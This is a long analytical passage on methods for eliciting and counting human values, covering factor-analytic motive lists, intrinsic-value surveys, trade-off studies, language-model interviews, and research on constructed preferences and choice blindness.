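The psychologist Steven Reiss set out to measure ends. In *Toward a Comprehensive Assessment of Fundamental Motivation*, Reiss and Havercamp (1998) started from a version of the regress argument, then looked for "fundamental motives", which are ends that everyone shares and that explain a significant amount of behaviour.

Reiss began with 25 motives from sources including theories of needs and a manual of mental disorders. He removed thirst because it explains little everyday behaviour, and wrote 8 to 18 statements for each of the others. Friends, relatives and colleagues suggested more. The first questionnaire had 328 statements, such as "I love to eat" and "I love parties". It left out statements that treat something as a means to something else, such as that sex is a good way to get to know someone.

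The researchers gave the questionnaire to 401 people and used factor analysis to look for a few hidden variables, called factors, that could explain the correlations between answers. For example, if people who love parties also tend to hate being alone, both answers might depend on one factor, which a researcher could name "social contact". Each statement gets a "loading" on each factor, a number that measures how closely the two are related. Researchers have to use their own judgment to name the factors and decide how many to keep.

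Reiss and Havercamp expected 24 factors. A standard graph of how much each additional factor explains suggested 12. They tried every number from 10 to 20 and chose 15 because it was the easiest to interpret. They revised the questionnaire and tested 380 more people, and this time 17 factors were the easiest to interpret. After another revision, they tested 341 more people and again found 15 factors the easiest to interpret.

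The 15 factors in this third study accounted for 53% of the variation in people's answers. Reiss and Havercamp then merged pain and anxiety, gave up on a separate scale for frustration, and found that a model with 15 factors fitted the answers of another 398 people closely. Ohio State University's *Fundamental Goals and Values Identified* (1998) lists the resulting desires:

- curiosity, food, sex, physical exercise and order
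- honor, family, social contact, social prestige and citizenship
- power, independence and vengeance
- avoiding rejection, and avoiding pain and anxiety

Reiss later added saving, bringing the total to 16. In the university's announcement, he said that nearly everything important that people want comes down to one or more of these desires. The factor analysis doesn't support a claim that strong, since the 15 factors left almost half of the variation in the third study unexplained. Some of that variation was probably random error, but some may reflect things that particular people care about.

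The list also cannot show that everyone has the same ends, because Reiss and Havercamp looked only for ends that everyone shares. Before collecting any data, they would have excluded counting blades of grass, the end Rawls imagines for one man. Although the statements avoid mentioning means, people can agree with them for instrumental reasons, as a salesman may if he sincerely loves parties because he finds customers there.

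Another group produced a different list of almost the same length. In *Psychometric Analysis of a Postulated Set of Evolved Human Motives*, Aunger, Foster and Curtis (2021) used evolutionary theory to propose 15 motives. Factor analysis of answers from 500 people in the UK supported 14 of them. Their list includes disgust, hoarding, play and creating things, but not independence, order or vengeance.

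### Lists from dictionaries and from sorted goals

Schwartz and Reiss could find only the values they had thought to include. One way to reduce this problem is to take the words from a dictionary, which assumes that languages have words for most things people care about. Boele De Raad and his colleagues selected 641 Dutch words for values, collected ratings from 634 people and found eight factors. *German-Dutch Comparison of Factors of Psycholexically Derived Values* compares these results with ratings of 496 German words by 456 people, and finds five factors shared by the two languages. In *Theory-driven versus lexical approaches to value structures*, Schwartz largely dismisses the problems that De Raad's group saw in starting from a theory.

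Wilkowski, Fetterman and colleagues (2019) used an even larger pool in *Lexical Derivation of the PINT Taxonomy of Goals*. They found 1,060 English words for goals and asked 1,026 people how committed they were to pursuing or avoiding each goal. The answers reduced to four dimensions: prominence, inclusiveness, negativity prevention (avoiding unpleasant things such as conflict) and tradition.

Talevich, Read and colleagues (2017), in *Toward a comprehensive taxonomy of human motives*, had 489 people in the United States sort 161 goals into groups by similarity instead of rating them. The goals came from earlier theories and studies, and included "being in love", "pleasing God", "avoiding stress" and "to procrastinate". The sorting took about 45 minutes.

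The researchers counted how often people had put each pair of goals in the same group. A program then merged the most similar goals into clusters, and those clusters into larger ones, until they formed a single tree. Near the top are three branches, which the researchers named meaning, communion and agency. These divide into nine clusters, including family, health, and morality and virtue, which divide further into 44 smaller clusters.

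Talevich and colleagues chose sorting because it shows which goals a person thinks belong together, whereas importance ratings indicate how much effort she might put into a goal. They told participants to set their own values aside, so an atheist could group "pleasing God" with "achieving salvation" without wanting either. The 44 clusters describe how people classify goals, not how many goals anyone has.

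### Why the counts disagree

| List | Starting pool | What people did | Number found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rokeach | Literature, interviews and trait words | Ranked | 36 |
| Schwartz | 56 values, chosen mainly from theory | Rated | 10, later 19 |
| Reiss and Havercamp | 328 statements | Rated | 15, later 16 |
| De Raad | 641 Dutch words | Rated | 8 |
| Wilkowski and colleagues | 1,060 English words | Rated | 4 |
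| Talevich and colleagues | 161 goals | Sorted | 3, 9 or 44 |

Older theories also vary in how many items they list. Talevich and colleagues cite Maslow's 5 needs, McDougall's 13 instincts and Murray's 44 "variables of personality". Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026) gathered 28 psychological inventories to build *Agent-ValueBench*, a test for AI systems. The inventories have 332 dimensions in total, an average of about 12.

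The items in the pool limit what researchers can find. Reiss's list of desires includes food, but Schwartz's list of values does not, because Schwartz does not count bodily appetites as values. The number of items on each subject matters too. A factor needs several related answers, so a subject with only one item could hardly become a factor, however much people cared about it. After their first study, Reiss and Havercamp added 110 items so that each of their 15 emerging factors would have eight.

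Adding different items to a questionnaire can change which values look like opposites. *What is the “Opposite” of a Value?* (Wilkowski, Williamson and colleagues, 2022) included goals that most people consider undesirable. Universalism then appeared opposite elitism instead of power and achievement, and tradition appeared opposite rebellion.

Other differences between the lists arise from how finely each one divides values. Talevich and colleagues' tree gives three, nine or 44 groups of motives from the same participants' data, depending on where it is cut. Reiss counts revenge as a separate desire, but even at the finest level of this tree, revenge shares a cluster with controlling others and making decisions for them.

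Researchers also have to decide when to stop dividing or merging, which often involves judgement. Three of Talevich's team settled on 44 clusters after a fair amount of debate. Reiss and Havercamp preferred whichever solution was easiest to interpret. When carers and relatives filled in a parallel questionnaire about people with intellectual disabilities, Reiss and Havercamp found 14 factors, none of which was social contact. They kept the statements about social contact anyway because they thought the desire was important, which brought the total back to 15.

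Concern for others, success or status, and tradition or conformity appear in several of the lists, although the researchers used different words and methods, so the lists are not arbitrary. But the number of entries depends so much on the researchers' choices that it is weak evidence of how many values people have.

### What people differ in and what a person values

Even if every researcher had found the same number of factors, it would not be the number of things that each person values for their own sake. A factor describes how answers vary together across people. Suppose four parents rate five things from 1 to 7:

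| | Their child's safety | Prayer | Old customs | Travel | New foods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 7 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Jonas | 7 | 6 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Kofi | 7 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Lucia | 7 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 6 |

Prayer and old customs correlate at 0.92, as do travel and new foods. Prayer and travel correlate at −1. A single dimension from tradition to novelty accounts for about 96% of the variation in these four columns, so a researcher would probably report one factor.

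But Ines may value prayer, old customs and her child's safety each for its own sake. Prayer and customs go together in the table because the same parents care about both, perhaps because they grew up in religious homes. That doesn't make either a means to the other, or both a means to "tradition". Ines might keep the customs even if she lost her faith.

The child's safety matters to every parent at least as much as anything else in the table, but it contributes nothing to the factor because everyone gave it a 7, leaving no variation for the analysis to explain. Reiss and Havercamp ran into this problem when nearly everyone agreed with many of their statements, so they reworded some to make the answers vary more. For example, they changed "My personal honor is very important to me" to "My personal honor is foremost in guiding my behavior". This is a sensible way to measure differences between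 people, but it makes the method least sensitive to whatever everyone values most.

Factor analysis could also find many factors among people who had only one intrinsic value. If psychological hedonism were true, some people would still get most of their pleasure from food, some from tidy rooms and others from winning arguments, so their answers would produce separate factors for food, order and power. Reiss and Havercamp present their 15 factors as evidence of 15 distinguishable intrinsic motives, against the view that doing things for their own sake is a single phenomenon. But the factors show only that people differ in 15 ways, which hedonism can explain as well as a theory of 15 intrinsic motives can.

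*Does the Value Circle Exist Within Persons or Only Across Persons?* (2017) places people and values on the same map, with each person nearest to the values they rated highest. Most individuals fitted Schwartz's circle well, though some did not. A man who puts power first, for example, will probably put achievement close behind it and universalism near the bottom. The result supports Schwartz's claim that the circle describes an individual's priorities, but it does not show whether the man wants power for itself.

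The questionnaires can be useful without answering that question. In *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*, scores on Schwartz's 57 portraits helped predict how people behaved. The lists can also remind people of things they care about but would not have mentioned, as the master lists did for Bond's business students. An interviewer could ask someone to rate Schwartz's 56 values, then apply the screening-off test to each of the highest-rated ones.

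## Trade-offs, thought experiments and conversation as ways to elicit values

People who fill in Schwartz's or Reiss's questionnaires never have to say whether they want a thing for itself or for what it brings. Spencer Greenberg, who founded Clearer Thinking, asked people this directly. For each of 60 possible values, such as "that people trust me", they could answer that they didn't value it, that they valued it but not intrinsically, or that they would still value it if they got nothing else from it.

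The survey began with a short lesson on this distinction, because few people have ever needed it. According to Clearer Thinking's *Which intrinsic values set different demographic groups apart?* (2018), Greenberg then kept only those who got at least two of three quiz questions right and could write a suitable definition of intrinsic value. This removed about 30% of the data and left 215 people.

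Greenberg (2018), in *Intrinsic Values*, a talk to effective altruists (people in a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good), reported how many of his American respondents called each of these things an intrinsic value:

| About oneself | About people one knows | About everyone |
|---|---|---|
| I feel happy: 74% | They feel happy: 69% | Humans are kind to each other: 60% |
| Others love me: 63% | They suffer less: 50% | Humans are free to pursue what they choose: 57% |
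| People trust me: 62% | They get what they want: 44% | People suffer less: 49% |

The nine percentages add up to 528, so the average respondent claimed more than five of these nine as intrinsic values, not counting the other 51 on the list. This is evidence against the view that people value only one or two things for their own sake. However, someone who values everyone's happiness could tick several of these boxes because of that one broad value. Respondents also did not have to give anything up to tick a box.

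The quiz shows that people understood the definition, but it doesn't show that they applied it all 60 times. A woman might know that money is a means, then tick "people trust me" without considering whether she would still value trust if it brought her no friends or work. Clearer Thinking expects the answers only to correlate with people's real intrinsic values, and Greenberg told his audience to take them with "a large grain of salt".

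He warned about two mistakes in particular. A man who imagines that he can't spend a pile of gold coins may still want them for a gold statue of himself, and someone who loves watching kittens play with yarn may value only the pleasure it gives her or the kittens.

Greenberg also described the opposite mistake, treating an intrinsic value as instrumental. He has heard people say they cultivate friendships because it helps them improve the world. He suspects they value friendship for itself but have come to believe that only one or two values are respectable, so they present everything else as a means to those. A laddering interviewer who took them at their word would record friendship as an instrumental value.

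### Age, sex and politics

For each of the 60 values, Greenberg calculated how well a person's age, sex, politics and involvement in effective altruism predicted whether they called it intrinsic, with the other three held constant. These were among the values most strongly associated with each group:

| Group | Values |
|---|---|
| Conservatives | God is pleased with me; those who do bad things are punished |
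| Liberals | Animals feel happy; nature is protected from damage by humans |
| Women | Humans are kind to each other; there are lots of different kinds of humans |
| Men | I experience more pleasure; I am able to get the things I want |
| Older people | Others continue to care about me; people trust me |
| Younger people | I am admired by other people; I suffer less |

The table shows what distinguishes each group, not what its members care about most. It omits feeling happy because people in every group valued that.

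Individual entries deserve little confidence. Testing 60 values against four characteristics meant 240 comparisons, and about 12 would pass the usual test of statistical significance by luck alone. The sample was also far from typical. Greenberg recruited partly through his own Facebook page and an effective altruism group, and 147 of the 215 people identified at least partly as effective altruists.

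A later survey covered 321 Americans and 92 values in 22 categories. Clearer Thinking's *Do progressives and conservatives hold opposing values?* (2019) reports that conservatism correlated with valuing spirituality (0.49), purity (0.31) and virtue (0.20). Progressivism correlated with valuing diversity (0.38), freedom (0.34) and nature (0.32). The correlations with age were weaker. Older people cared somewhat more about truth (0.21) and spirituality (0.18), and younger people about pleasure (0.21). Even the strongest correlation, 0.49, means that politics accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in how much people value spirituality.

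Many readers were surprised that progressives cared more about freedom, but different statements under the "freedom" and "spirituality" headings could have produced different results. The freedom statements were mostly about personal autonomy and included being free to make any choice about one's own body. The spirituality statements were mostly about organised religion.

### Paired worlds

In the same talk, Greenberg asked his audience to compare pairs of imaginary worlds. World A always contains slightly more happiness, and world B has something else that people might value:

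| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | Three people share a world, and one of them has all 30 units of happiness | The three have 29.9 units between them, in equal shares |
| Deception | Everyone has 30 units because a machine convinces them every second that they are winning the Nobel Prize | Everyone has 29.9 units and mostly accurate beliefs |
| Harm | The average is 30 units because someone brutally harmed a great many people, which led to slightly more happiness than it destroyed | The average is 29.9 units and nobody did this |

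A person who cared only about the total amount of happiness would choose A each time. Choosing B means giving up 0.1 units of happiness, whereas people in Cosker-Rowland's version of the experience machine gave up nothing by choosing reality. But the loss is so small that a listener may ignore it. A questioner could lower B's happiness to 25 units, then to 15, and note where the listener switches to A. The switching point would roughly measure how much she cares about whatever B offers.

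The first pair is meant to isolate equality, but someone who chooses B may instead want the two people in A who have no happiness to have some. To separate these motives, the questioner could compare a world where three people have 10 units each with one where they have 10, 10 and 11. Someone who only wanted to help the unhappy would not object to the second world, because nobody is worse off in it, while someone who valued equality for itself would think that something had been lost. Listeners may also treat happiness like money and assume that the 30th unit does its owner less good than the first, although the units already measure happiness.

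The second pair resembles the experience machine, but the listener compares two worlds from the outside, so attachment to her present life should influence her less. The pair is meant to isolate true belief, but the people in world A also seem to have lost their friendships, their work and any variety in their lives. A fairer pair would be two towns that differ in a single belief. In one, everybody wrongly thinks the town's founder was honest, and is slightly happier as a result.

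In the harm example, the 30 units are what remains after subtracting the victims' suffering. A listener may subtract it again, doubt that the scheme would work, or worry that its inventor will repeat it. She may also dislike how unevenly the happiness is spread, which was the issue in the first thought experiment. Asking about a third world, in which an earthquake causes the same suffering and later gains, would help. If she objects to that world just as strongly, she cares about the suffering or its distribution, and not especially about people harming one another.

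Even a carefully built pair of worlds can elicit a person's theory instead of her values. Greenberg once believed that, beyond himself and the people close to him, he valued only the happiness of conscious beings and their freedom from suffering. He later decided that he was wrong about himself, and that he also valued people believing true things and not doing great harm in order to do good. While he held the first view, he might have chosen world A because his philosophy required it.

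His audience also voted by a show of hands, so people could see how others were voting. None of the worlds contained the listeners or anyone they knew, so their answers could not show that one of them values her sister or her garden.

### Choosing between packages

Economists often judge how much people value something by what they would give up for it. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, applied this idea to 136 aspects of well-being gathered from philosophy, psychology, economics and their own discussions. The aspects range from health and freedom from pain to social status and being remembered after death.

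They assume that small changes in a person's life have roughly additive effects:

change in well-being ≈ m₁ × (change in aspect 1) + m₂ × (change in aspect 2) + …

Each m is a weight equal to the value of a little more of that aspect, given what the person already has. Economists call this a marginal utility.

To estimate the weights, they showed each of 4,608 Americans 30 pairs of options. The options in a pair differed in two, three, four or six aspects over the next four years. For example, one option might make a person's health "somewhat higher" while the other made their sense of purpose "much higher". People said which option they preferred and how strongly. A computer chose the aspects and the sizes of the changes at random, so the researchers could work out how much each aspect affected people's choices.

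Suppose one option is much better for "being a good, moral person", which has a weight of 0.40, and the other is much better for freedom from stress, which has a weight of 0.25. The difference is 0.15. On the researchers' scale, "much prefer" is 1 and "slightly prefer" is 0.14, so we would expect the average person to slightly prefer the first option.

In choices about their own lives, people gave the most weight to these six aspects, in this order:

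1. the overall well-being of themselves and their family
2. their family's happiness
3. their health
4. being a good, moral person and living by their own values
5. the quality of their family relationships
6. their financial security

Satisfaction with life came 11th of the 108 aspects in the main ranking. How much of the time people felt happy came 31st, and how happy they felt came 39th. Power over other people, social status and a higher income than others came at the bottom, with weights that were negative or close to zero. Much other research suggests that people care a good deal about status, so Benjamin and colleagues suspect that some respondents reported the preferences they would like to have.

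These results are awkward for psychological hedonism. A woman who wanted only her own pleasure would choose more happiness for herself over more happiness for her family, unless she expected her family's happiness to please her even more. The instructions told people to treat everything not listed as equal, but a hedonist can reply that people failed to do so.

Political differences were much larger in other scenarios, where people voted on policies that would affect everyone in the country. Liberals ranked the condition of animals, nature and the environment first among everyday aspects, while conservatives ranked it 113th. Conservatives ranked people's ability to have and raise children 8th, and liberals ranked it 111th. Greenberg's first survey had also linked liberals with nature and animals, and conservatives with having children. Because the two methods are very different, their agreement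 is better evidence of a real political difference than either result alone.

### Why a large weight is not an intrinsic value

Financial security came sixth, but most people want it for what it protects them from. The instruction to hold everything else equal should work like the screening-off test. If a man imagined more financial security with no change in his worries, his health or his family's prospects, he would choose it only if he valued it for itself. But he probably also imagines benefits that come with it, such as sleeping better. The researchers never asked people why they preferred an option, so the weight combines what an aspect is worth in itself with what people expect it to bring.

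Some aspects also contain others. The top-ranked aspect, "the overall well-being of you and your family", must include a good deal of health, happiness and security. It may rank highest because it covers so many things, and counting it as a separate intrinsic value alongside them would be a mistake.

A low weight doesn't rule out an intrinsic value either, because a weight depends on how much a person already has of the thing being weighed. Suppose a woman values health and friendship equally, with utility √health + √friendship. If her health is 81 out of 100 and her friendship is 16 out of 100, another point of health adds about 0.06 to her utility and another point of friendship adds about 0.12, so she would choose as if friendship mattered about twice as much.

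Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *What Do People Want?*, dealt with this by first asking people how much of each aspect they had, from 0 to 100, and then offering them changes of 1 to 8 points from that level. A person who prefers 2 more points of one aspect to 6 more points of another values a point of the first more than three times as much as a point of the second. The main estimates come from 574,282 choices about 126 aspects, made by 896 people recruited online.

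Parents valued a point of their children's health about 67 times as much as a point of the average aspect. Other aspects of family life, money and health typically had 5 to 20 times the average weight. Life satisfaction and feeling happy had only about twice the average weight or a little less, and status was again near the bottom.

For many aspects, people who had less of the aspect gave more weight to getting more of it. In a follow-up survey, the researchers asked people from the same pool of respondents why some people don't care about getting more of a given aspect. The pattern tended to be stronger for aspects where the usual answer was that such people already had plenty. A large weight can therefore reflect scarcity. Someone with heavy debts may give money a lot of weight until she pays them off and very little afterwards, although her intrinsic values haven't changed.

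The researchers say they asked about ends, "such as financial security or happiness", and not about means such as income. They use "ends" more loosely than this report does, because their list includes having enough money to pay for medicines, which people rarely want for its own sake.

To check whether people were trying to look good, the researchers asked respondents in the follow-up survey how far someone might play down wanting each aspect for fear of looking bad. These judgements accounted for about 15% of the variation in the weights, but correcting for them barely changed the order of the aspects. In a revised summary, Benjamin and colleagues conclude that their respondents value "family, money, and health (not necessarily in this order)".

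Much simpler questions gave nearly the same order. Ratings of how important each aspect was correlated at 0.84 with the logarithms of the weights, and ratings of how much people would give up for it correlated at 0.93. Because the match is with logarithms, each step up the importance scale multiplies the weight instead of adding to it. If one step quadruples the weight, two steps make it 16 times as large. An ordinary questionnaire could therefore make a value that dominates someone's choices look only slightly more important than the rest.

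A parent may truthfully list 30 values and still let three or four of them decide nearly every hard choice. We can't identify those few from the average list, because people's values varied far more within groups such as men, women, rich and poor than between them.

### Interviews by a language model

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) aims to describe human values in a form that developers could use to train AI models. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, it defines values as criteria that people use to make choices and that are "not merely instrumental". For example, when choosing a restaurant in which to reconnect with an old friend, you might look for one that is open and that allows an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion is a value by this definition, because it reflects something you cherish.

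They recruited 500 Americans who were representative in age, sex and politics. Each participant picked one of three difficult messages to a chatbot, such as a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion, and discussed with GPT-4 what the chatbot should consider in its reply. Many people began with a slogan or a rule. GPT-4 could respond in several ways:

- It could ask what good thing the rule was there to protect.
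- It could ask about a time when the person had lived by the value, and what she had paid attention to then.
- If she couldn't think of one, it could ask about someone she admired.

GPT-4 then checked that the answers were not merely instrumental and wrote a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to. The cards are much more specific than the usual names of values. For example, "honesty" might mean stating how strong the evidence is to one person, and speaking from the heart even when it feels risky to another.

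In a second stage, participants read stories that GPT-4 had written about someone who moved from one value to another, and said whether the person had become wiser. When most said yes, the researchers drew an arrow between the two cards. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows. The whole process took each participant about 15 minutes.

Almost all participants (97%) arrived at a card, including some who had started with "Abortion is murder". About 89% felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought the graph was fair. Klingefjord and colleagues found no relationship between how ideological a participant's first message was and how well represented they felt.

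Feeling represented is weak evidence that a card is accurate, because people may accept any thoughtful and flattering description. The participants were also discussing how a chatbot should advise a stranger, and a man may want it to respect the girl's independence without caring much about independence in his own life. The moral graph is even weaker evidence of what any one person values, because it records which values people judged wiser after reading stories designed to make a change of values look wise.

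The check for instrumental values is also doubtful. One criterion that passed was helping the girl find people with more life experience "that can help them get perspective". Most people would say perspective matters because it helps her choose well. The researchers could reply that they only exclude criteria that are merely instrumental, and they count paying attention to such things as part of living well. This recalls Moore's distinction between the parts of a good thing and the means to it. But nobody asked participants whether they would still care about finding an older adviser if the advice made no difference.

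### Values inferred from small talk

In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) tried to find people's values without asking about them. Twenty people in their twenties chatted with a bot called Day over several weeks, sending an average of 159 messages about work, friends, games and whatever else came up. Day had instructions to behave like a curious friend, and these did not mention values.

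A language model then read each person's messages and predicted their answers to Schwartz's 57-portrait questionnaire, which the participants had also filled in themselves. On a six-point scale, the predictions matched the participants' answers exactly 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. For two sets of random answers, these figures would be about 17% and 44%. The model's ranking of the values correlated with the participants' own at about 0.58, so the chats contained information about what people cared about, but not enough to replace the questionnaire.

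When participants saw the two sets of results as unlabelled charts, 15 of the 20 thought their own answers described them better and five preferred the model's. One of the five realised she had misread some of the questions. Another said that Koreans tend to choose the middle of a scale, and that the model's answers were bolder than hers.

Participants also rated replies that a model had written in their name to questions about wealth, community and subjects they had chosen. On a scale from 0% ("not like me at all") to 100% ("very much like me"), replies based on their chats averaged 77% and replies based on their questionnaires 73%. Replies based on random values still averaged 51%, because some people found them pleasant and general enough to accept. This is a good reason not to rely on whether people recognise themselves in a description.

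The model made its worst mistakes on subjects that people hadn't mentioned. One man gave himself 5 out of 6 for caring about his country's security, but the model gave him 2 because he had never discussed it. After reading the model's explanation, he began to think it was right. People may not mention a subject because they take it for granted, and a fluent explanation can lead them to give up a correct answer.

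A disagreement between a person's rating and the model's can also be useful. One woman rated her care for nature at 5, and the model gave her 2. She maintained that she cared but admitted she did little about it. Dewey would have taken her inaction as evidence about her values, while she might say she values nature and finds it hard to act.

By the end, 13 of the 20 were convinced that AI can understand human values. But even a perfect match with Schwartz's questionnaire would not have shown what anyone valued for its own sake.

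### What each method can find

Conversation is the best of these methods for discovering particular things people value that no researcher would think to list. Suppose a man has kept his dead father's workshop exactly as it was, and values it for its own sake. The workshop isn't on Greenberg's list or the economists', so a researcher using either list would miss it. But the man might well mention it during a month of small talk, and an interviewer could then ask what he pays attention to when he decides what to keep.

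It would probably miss his sister's safety, because nothing threatens it and he has no reason to bring it up. The economists' choices could miss it too, since he may give little weight to making her slightly safer. Greenberg's direct question has an advantage here, because a person can call something an intrinsic value even when he already has all he wants of it.

Paired worlds are the best way to check whether the workshop is an end. A questioner could ask the man to imagine that thieves replace every tool with a perfect copy, that he never finds out, and that he is slightly happier as a result. If he would still rather keep the originals, his own feelings are not all he cares about. That answer wouldn't show how much he cares about the workshop. To show that, he would have to compare it with other things he values, for example by saying how much smaller a house he would accept to keep it.

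Values that people are ashamed of are hard to elicit with any of the four methods. A woman may leave "I am admired by other people" unticked, choose her family over status in every trade-off, and talk thoughtfully to an interviewer about honesty, yet complain for weeks in casual conversation about a colleague's promotion. Her complaints could equally show that she wants admiration or that she hates unfairness. A questioner could find out more by asking how she would feel if the colleague had clearly deserved the promotion.

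## Whether questions reveal values or create them

A woman who tells an interviewer that she wants self-esteem for its own sake may have held that value for years, or she may have just worked out the answer. In 1991 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described a range of assumptions that researchers make about this. At one end, they assume that people have settled opinions on every subject and only need to be asked clearly. At the other, they assume that people have a few basic values and settled opinions on only the most familiar questions, so they work out most of their answers on the spot. In between, they assume that people have stable values that cover some questions but not others.

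One economic survey that Fischhoff quotes asked people what they would have paid to avoid getting tired easily on one recent occasion. Hardly anyone has put a price on that before. A respondent might work out an answer of £20 from how much he values feeling well and how much money he has, then say £50 if asked again a week later. A researcher who assumes that people have settled opinions would read too much into the £20, while one who assumes that they always improvise could dismiss a lifelong conviction.

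Fischhoff's second position leaves room for intrinsic values, because people need some basic values to work out the rest from. But questions about basic values can also be unfamiliar. Few people have had to say whether they want trust for itself or for what it brings, so they may improvise that answer too.

Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, describes evidence that people often construct their preferences while answering questions. Two ways of asking that should get the same answer can get systematically different ones. For example, people may choose a bet with a high chance of a small win over a bet with a lower chance of a large win, then put a higher price on the bet they turned down. Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, conclude that measuring preferences is more like building them than uncovering them, and propose a "building code" for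 doing it well.

The bets also show that a preference can change while the goal behind it stays the same. Both bets can only win the person money, which she presumably wants throughout, but the two questions lead her to weigh the size of the prize differently against the chance of getting it. If an interviewer asked what she wanted the winnings for, she might give the same answer after either question.

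*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), a paper about the human ratings that developers use to train AI models, distinguishes three reasons why people's answers vary. Suppose a man says on Monday that freedom matters most to him and on Friday that his family does. He may value both and have been thinking about different things on the two days. He may have no real view about which matters more. Or he may have picked whichever option was listed first. An interviewer can learn about two things he values from his changing answers only in the first case.

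### Reasons that people supply afterwards

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. When asked why they did something, people often name whatever cause seems plausible.

In one of their studies, 52 passers-by compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

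A laddering interviewer who asked these people about their choice would have started from a false reason. But position affected their belief about which pair was best, so it doesn't follow that they were wrong about wanting good stockings or about what they wanted them for.

Another of the studies poses more of a problem for anyone drawing a chain of reasons, because it shows that people can link the right two things but reverse cause and effect. Students watched an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him behave warmly and half coldly, while his looks and accent stayed the same. Most who saw the cold version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent irritating. They insisted that these features had made them dislike him, when in fact their dislike had made the features irritating. Someone might similarly say that she loves her brother because he is honest,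 when she values his honesty because she loves him.

Nisbett and Wilson also gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk woman accidentally drowns her baby. Leaving a description of the baby's messy crib out of some copies made no detectable difference to how moved the readers were. Yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the effect, and students who had not read it predicted much the same effect. If outsiders can guess how strangers will explain their reactions, the strangers may be guessing too.

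A stranger could guess the most common answers in values interviews. When a mother says she works hard "for my family", she adds little to what the interviewer could have assumed. She may still be right. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people give correct reasons when the real influence is obvious and plausible, as family is for many mothers.

They also admit choosing situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Critics who reanalysed a related study by Nisbett and Bellows found clear evidence that people had some access to their reasons. The studies therefore show that people can be confidently wrong about their reasons, but not how often they are wrong about what they care about most.

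People also misjudge what they would do in imaginary cases, so the screening-off test can go wrong even though it asks only whether a person would still want something, not what caused her to want it. Bibb Latané and John Darley showed that someone who hears a stranger in trouble is less likely to help when other people are present. When Latané and Darley described their experiments to people who had not taken part, those people said that the presence of others would make no difference to them. A man who says he would still want his job if nobody admired him for it may be making the same kind of mistake.

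### Defending a choice one did not make

Nisbett and Wilson could show that a group's explanations were wrong, but usually not that a particular person's was. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick to show this for individuals. They showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly handed over the photograph the person had not chosen and asked why they had chosen it.

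People immediately noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%). They detected no more than 26%, including those they mentioned only later. They explained choices they hadn't made with as much confidence, detail and emotion as the ones they had. Some reasons could only have been invented, as when a person who had chosen a blonde woman praised the other woman's dark hair. Others described the woman originally chosen, as when a man holding a picture of a solemn woman said he had picked her for her smile. Johansson and colleagues called the effect "choice blindness".

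Because a preference between two strangers' faces is hardly a value, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tried the trick on moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). Some rated statements of general principle, such as whether a society should put its citizens' welfare above their personal integrity. Others rated statements about issues in the news, such as government surveillance of e-mail.

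A slip of paper then came away from the questionnaire, so that two of the statements now had the opposite meaning while the ratings stayed the same. The researchers asked people to read out these answers and explain them. The results were:

| Result | Share |
|---|---|
| Reversals that people corrected | 47% |
| People who accepted at least one reversal | 69% |
| People who argued clearly for the opposite of their own view at least once | 53% |
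| Reversals that people missed after giving the most extreme rating possible | 31% |

People corrected more reversals when they had given stronger ratings, but those who said they had strong moral opinions in general corrected no more than the others did.

These people may still have had moral values. A woman who opposes surveillance may value both privacy and safety. When her answer appears to favour surveillance, she can sincerely defend it on grounds of safety. She has changed which side she defends, but both of her values may be the same as before. The reversal would still mislead an interviewer, whose ladder would now lead to safety and leave out privacy.

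### What the silent participants knew

Other researchers have repeated the basic result many times, with sounds, textures, tastes and smells as well as pictures. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, researchers altered three of each participant's questionnaire answers. Participants corrected 61% of the alterations, but 72% of participants left at least one uncorrected. So people often accept altered answers, though it is less clear that they fail to notice the changes.

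*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) tested this by asking people afterwards which choices the researchers had changed. In the first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs on a computer, which showed each person the wrong one eight times. They objected to 56% of the swaps at the time, and afterwards picked out 83% of the swaps they had let pass. Ten people had never objected, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

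The researchers also measured people's pupils, which widen when a person is surprised. People's pupils widened at the swapped pictures whether or not they said anything. That could reflect surprise without awareness, but it fits with most people saying they had noticed.

The second experiment used black-and-white photographs of women's faces, like the original study, and gave a less clear result. The 23 participants later identified only 29% of the swaps they had not mentioned at the time, but also only 53% of those they had mentioned aloud. They wrongly identified about 9% of the unchanged pairs as swaps. If participants remembered the swaps they noticed equally well whether or not they had mentioned them, these figures imply that they had noticed about half of the swaps they didn't mention.

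Participants in a computer experiment can suspect a fault in the program, but someone holding a printed card has less reason to doubt it. The 13% figure from 2005 is therefore not simply wrong, though it measures what people reported and probably understates what they noticed. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, found that people reported more mismatches when the experimenter seemed unreliable, which also suggests that politeness or trust keeps some of them quiet.

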